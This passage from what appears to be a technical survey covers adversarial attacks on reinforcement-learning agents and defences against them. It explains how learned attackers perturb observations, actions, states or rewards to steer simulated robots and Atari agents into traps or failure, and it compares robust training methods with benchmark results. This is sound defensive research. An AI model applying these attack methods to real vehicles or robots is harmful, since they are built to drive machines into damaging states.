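The transferred reward is the goal function. If the attacker's only aim in the example were to get the victim into the trap, it would receive 1 when the victim reached the trap and 0 when the victim reached the goal, regardless of the route, and the value of ŝ would be 0.59.

The most important special case in practice is a reward that depends only on the true states. The attacker already sees these states, since it decides what to show the victim in each one, so it can calculate its reward without seeing the victim's actions or knowing anything about the victim's policy. No-box access is therefore sufficient. Many harmful goals have rewards of this form, such as driving a car off the road or sending a robot into a particular room. An attack that compares the victim's movements with those of a target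 policy also has this form if it compares only states.

A goal that depends on the action doesn't qualify. For instance, an attacker that wants a machine to waste energy has to observe how much energy each action uses. But sometimes the attacker can infer the action from the change in state. If the delivery robot's state records whether the parcel is on the floor, the attacker can tell from two successive states that the robot has put it down.

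### The derivation by Russo and Proutiere

Russo and Proutiere (2019) independently reached nearly the same construction a year earlier in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Their transition probabilities are identical to p̂. Their reward is averaged over the next state as well as the victim's action, so it depends only on s and ŝ. In the left-or-right example, this reward is 0.94 for the false state and 0.16 for the true one. Any given attacker has the same expected return under both versions. The version by Zhang and colleagues keeps the reward's dependence on the next state, which makes the transition-only case easier to see.

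Russo and Proutiere state that the attacker needs to observe only the quantities that make up its reward. It can steer a victim into bad states by watching the states alone, but to minimise the victim's return it must also see the victim's rewards.

Russo and Proutiere also identify a practical difficulty, which is that the attacker has to choose from a possibly huge number of false states. An attacker that separately sets each of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 × 84 image has a very hard learning problem. For Pong, they reduced the image to four numbers, the positions of the two bats and the two coordinates of the ball. Their attacker could change one of these numbers by one pixel at each step. After 500 practice games, the victim's score had dropped from the maximum to almost the minimum.

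For tasks without such a compact description, they used DDPG, a learning algorithm for continuous actions. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the trained attack reduced the victim's return by 49.9% on average. The best existing gradient-based attack, with the same limit on the perturbation, reduced it by 14.5%. In CartPole, where the victim balances a pole on a cart, the trained attack reduced the return by 16.5% and the gradient-based attack by 6.3%.

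The paper also notes that if the victim is deterministic, two false observations that lead to the same action have the same value to the attacker. An attacker that can see the victim's actions can therefore learn the value of each action instead of each observation, which is far easier when there are millions of possible images and only a few actions.

### Attacks on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked the four-legged robot Ant, which they made walk the wrong way, as well as the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and the running HalfCheetah. The victims and the attackers both learned with PPO. The table shows the victims' average returns over 50 runs. "Largest action change" is the myopic attack from the earlier comparison. Robust Sarsa is an earlier attack that first learns the long-run value of each action and then pushes the victim towards actions with low value.

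| Robot | No attack | Largest action change | Robust Sarsa | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |

The trained attacker did the most damage every time. On Hopper and Walker2d it was only slightly better than Robust Sarsa, which already takes later consequences into account. But on HalfCheetah and Ant, Robust Sarsa more or less stopped the robots, while the trained attacker made them run backwards.

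Zhang and colleagues distinguish two reasons a victim can be vulnerable. Its neural network may respond erratically to tiny changes in the input, or its policy may be fragile even when the network works perfectly. The victim in their grid world is an example of the second, because it had no network and still kept entering a trap.

Networks that respond more smoothly address the problem of erratic responses. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the victim's action probabilities for a true state and for any permitted false one. This distance is the most by which the two sets of probabilities can disagree about any event. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Optimal attacks on Reinforcement Learning policies*, give a bound on the damage: an attack can change the victim's return by at most

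2δM / (1 − γ)²

where M is the largest possible reward, positive or negative. Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove a bound that is almost the same. It explains why smoothness helps, but it is rarely useful as a guarantee. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 20,000 δM, and two returns can never differ by more than 200M anyway. The bound therefore says nothing unless δ is below 0.01.

Training for smoothness still works in practice. Zhang and colleagues (2020) added a penalty to PPO for policies whose actions change when the observation changes slightly. The method, SA-PPO, had a return of 3,028 on HalfCheetah against the 2021 attacker, compared with −660 for ordinary PPO. But its return without an attack was 3,632, about half that of PPO.

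### What the victim can know

The victim can also treat a fixed attacker as part of the environment. In the two-player games of the last section, this leaves the victim with an ordinary Markov decision process, because it sees the true state. False observations hide the true state, so here the victim faces a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives an observation that depends on the state but may not identify it. The probability of each observation is ν(ŝ | s), the attacker's policy.

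Suppose the delivery robot knows exactly how its attacker behaves. The attacker shows the true cell number in cells 2 and 3, shows 3 in cell 4, and shows 4 in cell 5. A reading of 4 now always means cell 5, so the robot can turn round. But a reading of 3 could mean cell 3, where it should keep going, or cell 4, where it should deliver. To tell these apart, the robot needs a memory, which it didn't need before the attack. If it remembers that it has just read 3 and moved right, and it reads 3 again, it must be in cell 4.

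Zhang and colleagues (2021) confirmed this in their grid world. They froze the attacker and used a POMDP solver to find the best response, a policy with eight memory states that almost completely cancelled the attack. Such solvers only work for small problems, so Zhang and colleagues used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, for the simulated robots.

A real victim usually doesn't know what its attacker does, but it can track which true states are possible. Venkatesh and colleagues study a method that starts with the set of all states and removes those that couldn't have produced the latest reading. After each action, it works out where the remaining states could lead. The victim then takes the action with the best worst case over this set. The method applies this caution both while the victim learns and while it acts, and Venkatesh and colleagues tested the two separately on two grid worlds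 and CartPole. Most of the protection came from being cautious when acting. Victims that trained under attack but then acted as usual on whatever reading they received did about as well as victims with no special training. The cautious rule requires a search at every step and can make the victim too cautious when there is no attacker.

Even with unlimited computation, the victim may have no policy that is best in every situation. Zhang and colleagues (2020) give an example with three states and two actions, A and B. In state 1, A earns 1 and moves the victim to state 2, while B earns nothing and leaves it in state 1. In states 2 and 3, only B earns a reward. The attacker can disguise any state as any other, and γ is 0.99. The policy that is optimal without an attacker has a return of 100, but the attacker can reduce this to 0 by making it choose the wrong action every time. A victim that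 picks A or B with equal probability gets 50 from any starting state, whatever the attacker does.

The victim can guarantee itself 100 from state 2, but only by choosing B after every reading. If it starts in state 1, the attacker can show it the same readings, and it will choose B forever and earn nothing. The best policy from state 2 is therefore the worst from state 1. Memory doesn't help, because the readings can be identical in both cases. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, use the same example to prove that even a victim with memory may have no policy that is best from every starting state.

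Kaplowitz and colleagues then show that if the probability of each starting state is known, a best policy against the strongest attacker always exists, and they give the first algorithm for approximating it. They split each step into two, one in which only the attacker makes a real choice and one in which only the victim does. They then adapt an existing solver for games where one player sees everything and the other doesn't. Their largest test was the Atari game Freeway, with a planning horizon of only 12 steps.

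### Training victims against attackers

For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The victim trains for a while against a frozen attacker, then the attacker trains against the frozen victim, and the two steps repeat. During its own training, the victim receives only the false states. The table gives the victim's return without an attack, then under the strongest of six types of attack, which include hundreds of trained attackers.

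| Training method | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO with memory | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| SA-PPO (smoothness penalty) | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| ATLA | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Memory alone gives no real protection, presumably because a victim trained without an attacker doesn't learn to use its memory against one. Alternating training helps, but it helps much less than the smoothness penalty on the Ant, whose observation contains 111 numbers. The combination was the best method on all four robots, which fits the idea that fragile networks and fragile policies are separate problems.

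Alternating training has done worse in later tests. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, retrained several kinds of robust victim, each with a single method, and tested each one against 2,328 trained attackers. On HalfCheetah, ATLA without memory had a return of 5,401 without an attack and 343 against the strongest attacker. A smoothness penalty alone had a lower return without an attack, 4,903, but a far higher one against the strongest attacker, 3,796. The simulator and training settings differ from those used in 2021, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the table.

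Testing a victim against only a few attackers can make it look safer than it is, because an attacker's strength depends on many training settings, such as the learning rate. Andam and colleagues trained 432 attackers with different settings against each of six kinds of victim. The settings that produced the strongest attackers mostly differed from one kind of victim to another.

The same experiments show that a trained attacker can be far from the best one. Against ATLA on Hopper, the strongest of 600 attackers trained with the 2021 method reduced the return to 1,452, while the Robust Sarsa attack reduced it to 869.

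Training against strong attackers can also lower a victim's return when it isn't under attack. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, compared ordinary PPO with training against the strongest attacker they could find. Training against the attacker raised the Ant robot's worst return under attack from −3,107 to 1,648, but reduced its return without an attack by 68%. On the other three robots, that reduction was between 32% and 72%.

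Li and colleagues argue that this trade-off isn't necessary. They consider only false states for which the best action is the same as for the true state. This rules out examples like the one with three states, and an ordinary optimal policy is then also the most robust one. They attribute the trade-off to the learning process. A strong attacker drastically lowers the return of any policy with a weakness, including many that lie between a mediocre policy and a good one. A learner that improves in small steps gets stuck at a safe but mediocre policy because every small change lowers its return. In an example with two states, about a third of the starting policies got stuck this way.

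The proposed remedy is to train the victim against a weaker attacker, which changes the victim's action probabilities as much as it can at each step, and to mix in some ordinary training. Victims trained this way had a return on HalfCheetah of 4,837 without an attack and 3,181 under the strongest attack, compared with 1,412 and 1,079 for victims trained against the strongest attacker. This is slightly surprising because training against an attacker that doesn't plan ahead worked better even for victims that later faced attackers that do.

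Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also limit the attacker, but by a different amount in each situation. They give the example of a narrow bridge. In an open field, a victim can recover from almost any false reading, so a strong attack is useful practice. On the bridge, the same attack makes the crossing impossible, and the victim learns nothing from it. A *reward-preserving attack* must leave the victim a fair chance. Let Q be the best return available after action a in state s without an attack, and let Q_worst be the best return available against the strongest attacker. A permitted attack has to leave a return of at least

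Q_worst + α(Q − Q_worst)

within reach of a victim that has adapted to it. Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that the trainer chooses. If the two returns are 5,000 and 1,000, and α is 0.6, the victim must still be able to get 3,400.

Calculating these returns exactly would require solving the whole problem first, so Schott and colleagues estimate them. A network learns to predict the return of a slightly older copy of the victim for each size of perturbation. At each step, the attacker finds the largest size that meets the condition, then picks a size at random, usually below that limit. An ordinary gradient attack sets the direction of the perturbation, so the attacker learns only the size.

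In tests on HalfCheetah, victims trained with one fixed size of perturbation were robust mainly to that size. Training with random sizes gave broader protection, and training with reward-preserving attacks at α = 0.6 worked better still, whether or not the victim was attacked during testing. The main results come from a single robot, with three training runs per setting. The test attacks used gradients, as the training attacks did. Schott and colleagues did not report results against attackers trained with reinforcement learning, which would be a harder test.

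Andam and colleagues train the victim without an attacker. For each observation, they calculate limits on how much the victim's output could change within the perturbation set. From these limits, they estimate how likely an attacked victim would have been to take each recorded action, assigning higher probabilities to actions that turned out badly and lower ones to actions that turned out well. They then weight each stretch of recorded experience by the ratio of the attacked to the normal probability, multiplied over successive steps. The weighted average estimates the return under attack, so they don't need to collect more experience. Against the full set of trained attackers, this method had the highest worst-case return on all three robots they tested, including 4,111 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, its worst-case return of 1,569 was the highest of six methods, but its return without an attack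 was the lowest, at 2,600.

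## Attackers that choose a direction of error

The attackers in Zhang and colleagues (2021) choose a whole false observation at every step. That means choosing 11 numbers for the Hopper robot and 28,224 for an Atari agent, which usually sees the last four screen images of 84 × 84 pixels each. An attacker that starts learning with random changes gets little guidance, because random changes of the permitted size hardly affect the score in most games. Russo and Proutiere avoided this problem in Pong by reducing the screen to four numbers, but someone has to work out such a description for each new game.

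Sun and colleagues found a way to reduce the attacker's choice that doesn't depend on the game. A false observation harms the victim only by changing its next action. Pong has six actions, so however the attacker alters the 28,224 numbers in an observation, the effect is a change in six action probabilities. In their attack, PA-AD, a learned policy called the *director* chooses how these probabilities should change. The *actor*, which doesn't learn, then uses the victim's network to find a permitted false observation that produces that change.

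### The director and the actor

For example, suppose a victim in state s goes left with probability 0.6, waits with probability 0.3 and goes right with probability 0.1. The attacker can show it the true state or one of three false ones:

| False state | Left | Wait | Right | Change in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | (−0.1, 0, +0.1) |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | (−0.2, 0, +0.2) |
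| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | (−0.3, +0.3, 0) |

To shift probability from left to right, the director outputs the direction d = (−1, 0, 1). A and B both shift probability that way, and B shifts it further, so the actor shows B to the victim. C has a larger effect, but in the wrong direction.

The entries of d are between −1 and 1 and sum to zero, because any probability that one action gains must come from the others. The actor's choice, g(s, d), is the false state ŝ in B(s) that maximises

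‖π(· | ŝ) − π(· | s)‖

among those for which the change π(· | ŝ) − π(· | s) points in direction d. The bars stand for the length of the change. If no permitted false state shifts the probabilities along d, the actor can show the true state, because a change of zero also satisfies the condition.

A deterministic victim always takes the action its network scores highest. Against such a victim, the director chooses a target action, and the actor looks for the false state that maximizes the difference between that action's score and the highest score among the other actions.

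The constructed process has the same states as the victim's environment. Its actions are the directions d, or the target actions if the victim is deterministic. The transition probabilities and the reward are

p̂(s′ | s, d) = Σₐ π(a | g(s, d)) p(s′ | s, a)

R̂(s, d) = −Σₐ π(a | g(s, d)) R(s, a)

These formulas are the same as those for false observations, with g(s, d) in place of ŝ. As in Russo and Proutiere's version, the reward is an average over both the victim's action and the next state. The actor, like the victim, is now part of the environment. The director trains on the same kind of records as the attackers in Zhang and colleagues (2021), but these records contain the direction instead of the perturbation.

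In Pong, the director chooses six numbers that sum to zero, so only five are free. Against a deterministic victim, it just picks one of six actions. A directly learned attacker would have to set all 28,224 pixel values.

### Why the actor can always push as far as possible

The actor goes as far as it can in the chosen direction, and Sun and colleagues prove that this restriction doesn't weaken the best available attack. Suppose the best attack shifts the probabilities in some state only part of the way it could go along d. When the probabilities in a single state move along a straight line and nothing else changes, the victim's return either rises all the way, falls all the way, or stays constant. It can't have risen on the way to the best attack, because then leaving the victim alone in that state would have been better for the attacker. It must therefore have fallen or stayed constant,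 and it will continue to do so beyond that point, so going the full distance does at least as much damage.

The optimality theorem follows from this. For any frozen victim and any perturbation limit ε, an optimal director and the actor together reduce the victim's return as much as any permitted false observations could, from any starting state. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions and an actor that solves its problem exactly.

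The experiments only approximate these conditions. The director is a neural network with limited training, and the actor usually takes a single gradient step. For victims that act at random, Sun and colleagues also replaced the strict condition on direction with a score for the actor to maximise:

‖π(· | ŝ) − π(· | s)‖ + λ cos(π(· | ŝ) − π(· | s), d)

The cosine is 1 if the change points along d and −1 if it points the opposite way. The weight λ is normally 1. Varying it from 0.2 to 5 made little difference, and the average score of an attacked Pong agent stayed between −18 and −20.

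Using the smaller search space requires white-box access. The actor has to compute how the victim would respond to images the victim hasn't seen yet, and it needs the gradients of the victim's network to find a good image. A directly learned attacker only has to run the victim and record the rewards. Without white-box access, an attacker could use a substitute agent, as Huang and colleagues did, but the theorem would no longer apply. Sun and colleagues left this for future work.

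### Results on Atari games

Sun and colleagues tested the attack on eight Atari games. The victims were DQN agents, which acted deterministically, and A2C agents, which were trained with a policy-gradient method and sampled their actions from their policies. The director and the directly learned attacker trained with the same algorithm for the same number of steps. The table shows the victim's average score in some of the games. The gradient column gives the score under the most damaging of several attacks that do not train an attacker.

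| Game and victim | No attack | Best gradient attack | Directly learned attacker | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing, DQN | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Seaquest, DQN | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Pong, A2C | 20 | −11 | 20 | −13 |
| Breakout, A2C | 356 | 74 | 353 | 44 |

The director and actor did the most damage in all 13 combinations of game and victim, and reduced the DQN agent in Pong to the lowest possible score. Their lead over the best gradient attack was sometimes negligible, as in Seaquest. The directly learned attacker was close to useless in most games. It might have improved with much longer training, so the results show only that it learns slowly from images.

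Storing the image in 8 bits would erase most of these perturbations, as it would the smallest ones that Huang and colleagues tested. In Pong, no pixel of the DQN agent's input changed by more than about a twentieth of one brightness level. An attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the program after it had loaded the image. But the director and actor kept their advantage over the directly learned attacker when Sun and colleagues allowed larger changes. In BankHeist, with a limit of one brightness level, the directly learned attacker reduced an A2C agent's score from 1,228 to 1,132, and the director and actor reduced it to 436.

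### Results on simulated robots

Robots have continuous actions, so the director outputs a target for the victim's motor commands, and the actor finds the permitted observation that brings the commands closest to that target. The four victims and the limits on perturbation size are the same as in the last section.

| Robot | Numbers observed | Directly learned attacker | Director and actor |
|---|---|---|---|
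| Hopper | 11 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | −872 | −2,580 |

The largest difference was on the Ant, which has by far the largest observation. On HalfCheetah, the directly learned attacker did better.

Observation size can't be the only reason the method works. The state in MountainCar is just two numbers, yet with equal training the directly learned attacker reduced a DQN agent's return only to −128, while the director and actor reduced it to −199.45, almost the minimum of −200. Rewards in this task are sparse, so an attacker that begins with random changes rarely discovers anything useful. The actor makes large changes to the victim's behaviour before the director has learned which changes do harm.

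The director is also easier to train than an attacker learned directly. On Walker2d, Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of training settings for each method. Around a fifth of the combinations produced a director that brought the victim's return below 2,000. Only one produced a directly learned attacker that did so, and most left the return between 4,000 and 4,500, about the same as without an attack.

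These attacks also lower the returns of the robust victims in the last section further than the directly learned attacker did. On the Ant, the best of those victims, which combined alternating training with memory and a smoothness penalty, had a return of 3,765 against the directly learned attacker but only 220 against the director and actor. The return of SA-PPO, the victim trained with only the smoothness penalty, fell from 2,511 to −1,296.

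Sun and colleagues then used their own attack for alternating training. The Ant victim trained this way had a return of 5,469 without an attack and 2,986 in the worst case. The Hopper victim had a return of 1,529 against the directly learned attacker and 2,521 against the director and actor, so developers still need to test a victim against both attacks.

Some robust Atari agents resist these attacks well. One BankHeist agent, trained so that small perturbations rarely change its action, lost no reward to any attack limited to one brightness level. If no permitted image changes the victim's action, all of the director's choices have the same effect.

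### Learning which sensors to disturb

In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker that computes the direction of the perturbation from a gradient and learns how to distribute it over the victim's sensors. They motivate this with a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal without touching any hazards. The robot still reached the goal when they spread the perturbation evenly over its sensors, but it ran into hazards and never arrived when they concentrated the same total on what it sensed in front of it.

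The constructed process, which they call an *adversarial victim-dynamics MDP*, again treats the frozen victim as part of the environment, but as a part that the attacker knows completely. The attacker changes the i-th number in the observation by

ηᵢ = ε · mᵢ(s) · sign(∂J/∂sᵢ)

J is a loss that grows as the victim's action moves away from its usual one. The attacker learns the mask m, which gives each sensor either a large weight β or a small weight 1 − β. With β = 0.75, for instance, the attacker changes the important sensors by 0.75ε and the others by 0.25ε. The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's, plus terms that favour less random behaviour by both.

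This attacker plans ahead only when choosing where to apply the perturbation. It takes the sign of each change from the same kind of gradient as the myopic attacks, which push the victim away from its usual action without regard to where the victim ends up. A director can instead steer the victim towards a particular wrong action.

The experiments used two simulated four-legged robots that observe 34 numbers. On Aliengo, the STAR attack lowered the average reward per step from 0.941 to 0.622, and the best gradient attack lowered it to 0.674. On ANYmal, STAR lowered it from 1.141 to 0.714, and the best gradient attack lowered it to 0.782. STAR's reduction on ANYmal is 37%, but the paper reports 45% because it divides by Aliengo's reward without an attack instead of ANYmal's.

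Zhang, Duan and colleagues compared STAR only with random noise and gradient attacks, so there is no evidence that it is stronger than a directly learned attacker or a director. Their two theorems about when an attack succeeds don't help, because both depend on the sum of the changes in the probabilities of all the victim's actions. That sum is always zero, since the probabilities always add up to one. The supposedly necessary condition for success therefore always holds, and the supposedly sufficient condition holds only for an attack that changes nothing.

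### Agents with visual world models

According to *SEBA* (2025), earlier attacks on agents that see images, including Sun and colleagues' attack, covered only Atari games, where the agent chooses from a short list of actions. More recent work also covers agents that control a body from images using a *world model*, a network that learns to predict how the environment will develop. *WMAttack* (2026) automatically searches for the attack type and settings that work best against frozen agents of this kind, and *ARB4WM* (2026) compares white-box attacks on four related agents.

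*CIVA* attacks DreamerV3, a widely used world-model agent whose input is a colour image of 12,288 numbers. Like Sun and colleagues' attack, it makes the search smaller, but by restricting the image changes themselves. Before the attack, it runs the frozen victim and computes a perturbation for each of 600 images that lowers the future return predicted by the victim's *critic*. A standard matrix method then extracts the 32 patterns that account for most of these perturbations. During the attack, CIVA chooses only the strengths of the 32 patterns for each image, using eight gradient steps. It averages the strengths over time so that the perturbation doesn't flicker.

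The attacker uses the victim's critic to estimate future returns, so it does not have to train a policy with reinforcement learning, and no reward is transferred. However, the attack assumes that images which lower the critic's value estimates also make the agent act badly.

On a simulated walking task, CIVA reduced the average return from 952 to 704. The choice of patterns mattered, since 32 random patterns reduced it only to 887. Searching over all the pixels with the same critic reduced it to 832. In Pong, CIVA lowered the average score from 21 to 3. These averages come from only five episodes per method, and the attacks could change each pixel by up to 24 brightness levels, far more than in the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

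The same tests include a baseline labelled "PA-AD", with a return of 787 on the walking task and a score of 17 in Pong, but the paper's appendix describes it as a policy that outputs the perturbation itself and learns from the victim's reward with the sign reversed. It has no director or actor, so it is a directly learned attacker despite its label. CIVA's lead over it therefore can't be used to compare CIVA with the method of Sun and colleagues. The Pong result does fit their finding that directly learned attackers perform poorly on images, because an attack that simply changed the victim's action probabilities as much as possible lowered the score to 7 in the same test.

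## Attacks on states, observations, actions and rewards together

Besides giving the delivery robot a false reading, an attacker could push it into the next cell, change the command sent to its motors, or alter the reward in its log. McMahan and colleagues model all four kinds of interference in a single constructed process, their meta-MDP. An attacker that controls any combination of them can then look for its best attack with ordinary planning or reinforcement learning.

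### Four moments in one step

McMahan and colleagues divide each time step into four moments and let the attacker change one value at each. A dagger marks a value the attacker has chosen.

1. The environment is in state s. The attacker may replace it with s†, and the victim's sensors then produce an observation o of s†.
2. The attacker may replace o with o†. The victim picks action a with probability π(a | o†).
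3. The attacker may replace a with a†. The environment then produces a reward r for taking a† in the current state.
4. The attacker may replace r with r†. The environment moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), where s and a are the state and action as the attacker left them.

Each moment has its own set of permitted changes, which can depend on what has already happened in that step. If the set contains only the original value, the attacker can't interfere at that moment. The observation attacks in the earlier sections are the case where changes are allowed only at the second moment.

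The attacker's state must hold everything about the current step that still matters. At the four moments it is s, (s, o), (s, o, a) and (s, o, a, r), in that order. When the next step begins, the attacker needs only the new state.

At the fourth moment the attacker receives a score g(s, a, r), which is its goal function with the victim's reward in place of the next state. The formula for R̂ had to average over the actions the victim might have taken, because the attacker's state there didn't include the action. Here it does, so the attacker receives the score for what actually happened.

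For example, suppose the attacker can shift both the robot and its reading by one cell, and only wants to cause damage. The robot has just arrived at the office door in cell 4.

| Moment | Attacker's state | What the attacker does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Pushes the robot into cell 5 | The sensor reads 5 |
| 2 | (5, 5) | Changes the reading to 4 | The robot decides to put the parcel down |
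| 3 | (5, 4, put down) | Nothing | The parcel falls down the stairs, for a reward of −50 |
| 4 | (5, 4, put down, −50) | Nothing | The attacker scores 50 and the run ends |

An attacker that controlled the motors could have left the reading at 5. The robot would have decided to move left, and the attacker could have changed that command to "put down" at the third moment.

### A small error in the discount

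The constructed process takes four moves for every step in the corridor, so a discount factor of 0.9 per move would shrink later scores much too fast. McMahan and colleagues instead use γ^(1/4) per move, which is about 0.974 when γ is 0.9, so that the combined discount factor over four moves is 0.9.

The attacker's best return in the constructed process is γ^(3/4), or about 0.924, times its best return in the original one, not equal to it as they state. The score for the first step arrives after three moves, which discounts it by this factor, and every later score is discounted by the same extra factor. The best observation attack from cell 2 gives the attacker a return of 39.2 in the corridor but 36.2 in the constructed process. The factor is the same for every attacker, so the best attack doesn't change. Dividing each score by γ^(3/4) makes the returns equal.

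### What the attacker's score counts

McMahan and colleagues give two standard choices for g. For a reward-minimising attack, g is −r. For a behaviour-targeted attack, g is 1 when the victim's action matches the target policy's action in that state, and 0 otherwise.

Both are calculated from the values after the attacker's changes, which can produce misleading scores. An attacker that can replace any action could insert the target policy's action at every step and get a perfect score, whatever the victim chose. That is fine if the attacker only cares about what the machine does, but if it wants the victim itself to choose the target action, the attacker's state must also include the victim's original choice.

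Changing the reward causes a similar problem. A frozen victim picks its action from π(· | o†), and the next state depends only on the state and the action. The false reward r† affects neither, so it changes the attacker's score but not the victim's behaviour. Suppose the attacker can shift the robot's readings and also write any of the corridor's rewards into the log. It can keep the robot rolling back and forth between cells 4 and 5 forever and record −50 for every move, for a return of 50 / (1 − 0.9) = 500. The robot really loses only 1 per move, or 10 in total, far less than the penalty for losing the parcel. An attacker that wants to do real damage should therefore base its score on the original reward.

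Reward changes do affect a victim that is still learning. They can also affect a frozen victim with memory if its policy takes past rewards as an input. The attacker's state must then include that memory, as before.

### How hard it is to find the best attack

The number of states in the constructed process is at most

|S| + |S||O| + |S||O||A| + |S||O||A||R|

where the bars stand for the number of states, observations, actions and possible rewards. The corridor has five cells, five readings, three actions and four rewards, which gives 5 + 25 + 75 + 300 = 405 states, apart from one that marks the end of the run. This number is *polynomial* in the size of the original problem, which means that it grows no faster than a fixed power of it. Standard algorithms can solve a decision process in polynomial time, so an attacker that knows π and the environment can compute its best attack in polynomial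 time too. One that knows neither can learn a near-optimal attack from a polynomial number of practice steps.

The number of possible rewards has to be finite because the reward is part of the attacker's state. If the attacker can't change rewards, it can leave them out of its state, and the number no longer has to be finite. For a victim with memory, the bound depends on the size of a table that lists the victim's response to every possible history, and that table grows exponentially with the length of the history. Even for a victim without memory, a polynomial bound is only useful for problems small enough to write out as tables, which rules out Atari games because they have far too many possible screens.

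For larger problems, McMahan and colleagues consider *linear* decision processes, where p(s′ | s, a) is the dot product of two lists of d numbers. The list describing s and a is known, and the list describing s′ is unknown. The difficulty of learning then depends on d instead of the number of states. If the environment and the victim's policy are both linear, so is the constructed process, and its d exceeds the larger of their two values by at most one. A neural network policy is usually not linear in this sense.

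McMahan and colleagues add that the construction for false observations by Zhang and colleagues lacks this structure, because its transition probabilities multiply π by p. That is a problem for an attacker that doesn't know π. An attacker that does can average the known lists over the victim's possible actions:

Σₐ π(a | ŝ) φ(s, a) · μ(s′) = [Σₐ π(a | ŝ) φ(s, a)] · μ(s′)

φ describes the state and action, and μ describes the next state. The bracketed term is a known list of d numbers, so the process is linear even if the victim is a neural network.

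McMahan and colleagues tested three of the four attacks, one at a time, on a 10 × 10 grid. The victim had 20 steps to walk from one corner to the opposite one. It earned 1 for every step at the goal and lost 20 whenever it entered a cell with lava. The attacker could interfere only in two unmonitored areas, where it could make any change.

| Attack | Victim's return |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Changes the victim's true position | 0 |
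| Changes the observed position | −100 |
| Changes the action | −160 |

Moving the victim around did the least damage of the three attacks, although it looks like the most powerful. McMahan and colleagues explain that a victim placed in lava immediately walks out, whereas the other two attacks made it keep walking in.

### Changing only the actions

An attack on actions alone is a simpler case. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, write out its constructed process for an attacker that adds a perturbation δ to a robot's motor commands. No entry of δ may exceed ε, and the attacker chooses δ without seeing the command. For a reward-minimising attack,

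p̂(s′ | s, δ) = Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a + δ)

R̂(s, δ) = −Σₐ π(a | s) R(s, a + δ)

The attacker's choice now appears in p and R instead of π, because the victim reads its sensors correctly and the attacker changes what happens after the victim issues a command. If the attacker could see each command and replace it with any other, as in the grid, the victim's policy would no longer matter.

Choi and colleagues study an attacker that can't change the command directly. It picks the action it wants in each state and tries to fool the victim's machine-learning models into choosing it.

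Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an attacker to steer simulated robots to a place the attacker chose. The attacker's reward at each step was how much closer the robot had come to that place, with a penalty of 1 if the robot reached its own goal. The attacker scored 1 each time the robot reached the chosen place.

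Lee and colleagues expected this attack to be harder than an observation attack, because a victim that sees its true position can correct the error at the next step. The attack still worked. In runs of 1,000 steps, a simple robot reached the attacker's goal 11.1 times on average and its own goal 0.8 times. A robot with car-like steering was harder to divert, reaching the attacker's goal 5.5 times and its own 4.7 times.

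These attackers saw only the victim's commands and the distance to the attacker's goal. Attackers that also saw the victim's sensor readings did worse, averaging 6.2 arrivals for the simple robot and 1.5 for the car. More information can't weaken the best possible attack, since an attacker could ignore it, so the difference must come from training. Lee and colleagues suggest that the commands already contain enough information and that the rest acts as noise. The averages come from five training runs, whose results varied a lot.

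Attackers can also change actions to mislead a victim that is still learning, as in *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

### When the victim commits first

A victim trained against one known attack may fail against a different one, so McMahan and colleagues look for the policy that does best against the strongest response to it. They treat defence as a leader-follower game, or *Stackelberg game*. The victim, as leader, commits to a policy, and the attacker studies it and responds with the attack that best serves its own goal. If several attacks serve that goal equally well, the victim has to assume the attacker will choose the one that hurts the victim most.

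Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is computationally easy, but finding the best policy to defend against attacks is not. McMahan and colleagues show this with an attacker that can give the victim only one observation, o(s), in each state s. Several states may share the same observation, so the victim faces an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process. Any method that solved every defence problem would therefore also solve every such process, which is known to be hard.

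A victim without memory needs one action for each reading. If several states can give the same reading, the right action depends on how often the victim visits each of them, which depends on its actions after the other readings. It therefore can't optimise the action for each reading separately. With 20 readings and three actions, there are about 3.5 billion policies to compare.

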